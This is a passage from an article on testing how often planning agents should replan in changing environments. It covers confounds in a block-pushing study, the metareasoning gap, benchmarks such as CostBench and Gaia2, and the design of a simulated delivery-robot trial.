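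With plans of equal size, replanning at every step succeeded on 16.9 more tasks than replanning every four steps (95 percent interval 11.6 to 22.2). Replanning at every step also took about four times as much searching, so the gain could come from the extra searching, from correcting the model's errors before they accumulate, or from both.

The gap disappeared when the slower schedule received as much computing as replanning at every step, with the extra used for more search rounds. The slower schedule was then ahead by 0.5 tasks, with an interval from −5.5 to +6.7. That interval is too wide to prove that the two are equal, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. When the extra computing went into more candidates instead, replanning at every step stayed ahead by about ten tasks.

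In a second check, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so the planner's predictions were exact. Successes still fell from 60 with replanning at every step to 42 with replanning every four steps. With no model error to correct, the benefit of frequent replanning had to come from searching again and moving the horizon forward. The researchers didn't test replanning at every step with eight rounds, so frequent replanning may still help even when the search is thorough.

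The result is weak evidence about how often to replan in a volatile world. Only the pusher's actions moved anything in the simulation, so new observations never revealed outside changes. Plans also took effect instantly, although on the researchers' computer a plan with eight rounds took 77 milliseconds to compute and one with two rounds took 19. In a live test, the schedule with eight-round plans would therefore act on older observations, even though both schedules made the same total number of predictions.

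The study found another confound in its tests of rules that trigger replanning, for example when the block is not where the model predicted. Of 13 versions of such rules, four succeeded on clearly more tasks than replanning equally often at random times. But the rules replanned more often near the start of each task, when most successes were decided. The researchers therefore ran each task with the replanning schedule that the same rule had produced on a different task. None of the 13 clearly beat this shuffled control, so most of their advantage apparently came from replanning early, not from responding to events. The tasks were very similar and had no outside disturbances, so the rules had little to respond to. Such rules could help more in a changing environment, but testing that would require the shuffled control.

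### The metareasoning gap

Before comparing adaptive agents, a tester should check that the environment gives them something to gain. Lin and colleagues measure the potential benefit of thinking with the metareasoning gap:

gap = expected cost without planning / expected cost with optimal metareasoning

An agent that doesn't plan follows a simple initial rule, such as heading straight for the goal. If the gap is 1, thinking can't help. Calculating the optimal metareasoning policy is impractical, so Lin and colleagues divide by the cost of the best policy when planning is free. That cost can't be higher than the true denominator, so the result is an upper limit on the gap. These are the figures for their grid worlds:

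| Environment | Cost without planning | Cost of best policy | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong winds, various penalties for thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Strong winds, various penalties for acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| High penalties in the starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with winds that aid recovery | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

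The last two environments show how the measure can mislead. Lin and colleagues' method did much better in the last one, even though the gap at the starting cell was smaller. The added winds reduced that gap by helping an agent that didn't plan, but they increased the gap in many other cells. Calculating the gap at several points along typical routes is therefore safer.

A large gap shows that planning is valuable, but one fixed amount of planning might provide nearly all of the benefit. A second ratio, suggested here, measures how much adapting could still help. It divides the time taken with the best fixed setting by the time taken by a planner that knows every coming change. Suppose the delivery robot takes 300 seconds without planning, 110 with the best fixed setting and 100 when it knows every coming change. The metareasoning gap is at most 3, but the second ratio is only 1.1, so no adaptive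 rule can save more than ten seconds over the fixed setting. The tester should use the same fixed setting at every rate of change, since the main reason to adapt is that the rate may vary.

Comparing the agent with a planner that has an accurate model also keeps a tester from blaming planning depth for failures caused by model error. In the pushing study, the researchers made the table slightly more slippery than in training, at four increasing levels. With replanning at every step, the learned model's successes fell from 33.7 to 4.0, while the planner with exact predictions still succeeded on 44 tasks. Replanning more often with the same wrong model recovered little of the loss.

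### What to record besides success

A stale action is one that an agent takes after a relevant change has occurred but before it has observed the change. Suppose the robot sees an open door at 10 seconds, someone locks it at 12, and the robot turns toward it at 14. The turn is stale if the robot hasn't yet observed that the door is locked. If it received a message about the lock at 13 seconds and turned anyway, the error is in how it used the message. The tester should count that error separately, because fresher observations would not prevent it. Counting stale actions is better than measuring the age of observations, because an old observation does no harm if nothing relevant has changed.

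The replanning rate should be the number of replans per step rather than per task, because a successful agent finishes sooner and stops adding to its total. In the pushing study, replanning at every step used about 3.8 times as much computation per step as replanning every four steps, but only 2.9 times as much per task.

Plan distance measures how much an agent changes its earlier plan. The tester should compare it with how much the best plan changed. If a closed door changes two of the 20 steps in the best route but the robot replaces 15, most of its changes were probably unnecessary. When several routes are equally good, the tester should use the one closest to the robot's old plan.

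### Three benchmarks and their latest results

CostBench, Gaia2 and EvoHarnessBench all involve change, but they test different abilities:

| | CostBench | Gaia2 | EvoHarnessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Tool prices, available tools, user preferences | Messages and other events on a simulated phone | The tools, written skills and specialist agents on offer |
| When it changes | Between the agent's actions | At any time, including while the model reasons | Between stages, never during a task |
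| What it scores | Match with the cheapest plan, cost, task completion | Actions that alter the phone's data, including their timing | Success on new tasks and on earlier ones |

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks that they can complete with many combinations of tools. Each tool has a price, so the researchers can calculate the cheapest sequence. Task completion is a poor measure of planning here. GPT-4o completed 90 percent of the shorter tasks but found the cheapest sequence in only 14 percent of them. A simple rule that always picks the lowest average price found it in 11 percent.

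GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 96 percent of the shorter tasks when nothing changed. Its rate fell by about 20 percentage points when prices changed partway through, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 40. On the hardest version with changing prices, GPT-5's rate was 35 percent. Price changes lowered success rates more than tool outages did, although they altered the best plan less. Agents received a notice when a tool stopped working but had to discover new prices, which fits earlier evidence from STT-Arena and BlindToChange that agents often miss changes.

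Some changes can also make a task easier. Removing tools had no consistent effect in CostBench, perhaps because it left fewer sequences to compare. A tester can check whether a change affects the task's difficulty by adding a static version that starts in the changed state. If the agent does well on that version but badly when the same change happens midway, it is struggling to adapt.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues trained small models on examples of agents dealing with changes generated by DynaWeave. The smallest model's completion rate on CostBench rose from 3 to 70 percent, but completion doesn't show whether the model found the cheapest plans.

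Gaia2 is the most direct test of planning depth among the three, because its clock keeps running while the model reasons. One task is to ask several colleagues who will order a cab, and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes. The best model in the original tests succeeded on only 8.5 percent of the timed tasks. In Jung and colleagues' newer tests, the best of 15 combinations of model and agent software reached 34.4 percent. On tasks that require adapting to new events, the highest score in the newer tests was 37.5 percent, but Claude 4 Sonnet had scored 42 percent in the original tests, which suggests that results from different setups are hard to compare. Jung and colleagues didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version, leaves out the timed tasks, which it counts among the farthest from being solved even in English.

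*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests slower change. It adds tools, skills or specialist agents in stages and checks whether an agent can still do its earlier tasks. Performance on those tasks fell by at most 5.3 percent as tools were added, 4 percent as skills were added and 34.7 percent as specialist agents were added. The last figure comes from a set of 63 tasks, of which the agent passed only about 4 percent, so the drop may reflect changed results on very few tasks.

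Ke and colleagues also let one memory-based agent learn with the full set of tools from the beginning, to separate the effect of change from the effect of having more options. It passed 37.9 percent of tasks, compared with 38.6 percent when the set grew in stages, so gradual change did not seem to be the difficulty. Nothing changes during a task in EvoHarnessBench, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent commits to a plan for too long. It is more useful for checking whether stored lessons, such as a learned rule for when to replan, remain valid as an agent's tools change.

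### A small test design

Suppose a team wants to know whether its delivery robot should replan at fixed intervals or when it learns of a change on its route. The team simulates 100 trips, each through 20 doors. Passing a door takes three seconds, and the robot has to arrive within 90 seconds. Each door has a 0, 0.1 or 1 percent chance per second of opening or closing.

The team compares six strategies:

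- a reactive policy, which heads for the nearest open door in the right direction
- replanning at every door, with half a second of computing per plan
- replanning every four doors, with two seconds per plan
- planning once, with ten seconds of computing
- replanning when a sensor or message reports a change on the route
- replanning on the schedule that the previous strategy produced on a different trip

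The three fixed strategies each use ten seconds of computing per trip. The team adjusts the plans of the last two to average ten seconds. If a locked door stops the robot, it plans again, and the team counts the extra computing.

Six strategies, three rates of change and two clock settings make 36 conditions. A planner given every door's future states adds three more, one for each rate, because it needs no live version. Running each trip three times gives 300 runs per condition and 11,700 in total. At about 70 seconds per run, that takes roughly 23 hours on ten computers. Runs shouldn't share a processor, since they would slow each other's planning.

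With 300 independent runs per condition and a success rate near 70 percent, the difference between two strategies would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If all three runs of a trip always had the same result, there would in effect be only 100 runs, and the margin would be about 13 points. Comparing strategies trip by trip usually narrows these margins. For the same amount of work, running 300 different trips once each would give more precise averages than running 100 trips three times, but it wouldn't show how much results vary by chance on the same trip.

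That variation can be large. Jung and colleagues ran 50 Gaia2 tasks seven times on each of three versions of the testing software. Two runs of the same task gave different results about as often on the same version as on different versions. Results also depend on which tasks are chosen. With the same planner and settings, one model in the pushing study succeeded on 38 of 64 tasks in one set and 28 of 64 in another.

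The team should choose the best fixed interval on separate practice trips and decide in advance which comparison will settle the question. Otherwise, with so many conditions, some strategy will probably look good by chance. The results could then point to these explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Success is much lower with the clock running, mainly when doors change often | The robot computes for too long before acting |
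| Success falls as doors change faster, even with the clock paused | It commits for too long or misses changes |
| The event-based strategy beats fixed intervals but not its shuffled schedule | It replans at a good stage of the trip but gains little from the reports |
| The informed planner also fails | The trips are too hard, and better planning depth can't fix that |

### Whether simulated change resembles real change

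Even a well-controlled test may favor the wrong strategy if doors in the simulator don't change the way they do in the building. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they set the changes in CostBench by hand and that the simulation leaves out real delays and random failures. They also spread the changes about evenly over each task and kept the goal reachable. Real changes may come in clusters and leave an agent with no way to succeed.

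The average rate of change can hide such differences. Suppose the doors in two buildings change 60 times an hour. In one building the changes are spread evenly, and in the other they all occur in the ten minutes when people arrive for work. During those ten minutes, the second building changes six times as fast as the first. An interval that suits the first building will be too long for the second during the rush and needlessly short afterward.

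A team can make its simulator more realistic by replaying recorded changes from the building. But the robot's logs contain only the changes it detected, so the more changes it misses, the more its logs will underestimate volatility. Door sensors or building records would give a better estimate. Replayed changes also can't respond to the robot, whereas someone in the building might hold a door open for it or close one because it is in the way.

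A small trial in the building can show whether the strategies rank in the same order there as in the simulator. If they don't, the team should compare how often changes occur in the two settings, whether they cluster, and how quickly the robot learns of them. If the rankings do match, that supports the simulator's results only for conditions like those in the trial, so a trial during a quiet week of deliveries wouldn't show how the robot will cope when a fire drill closes half the doors.
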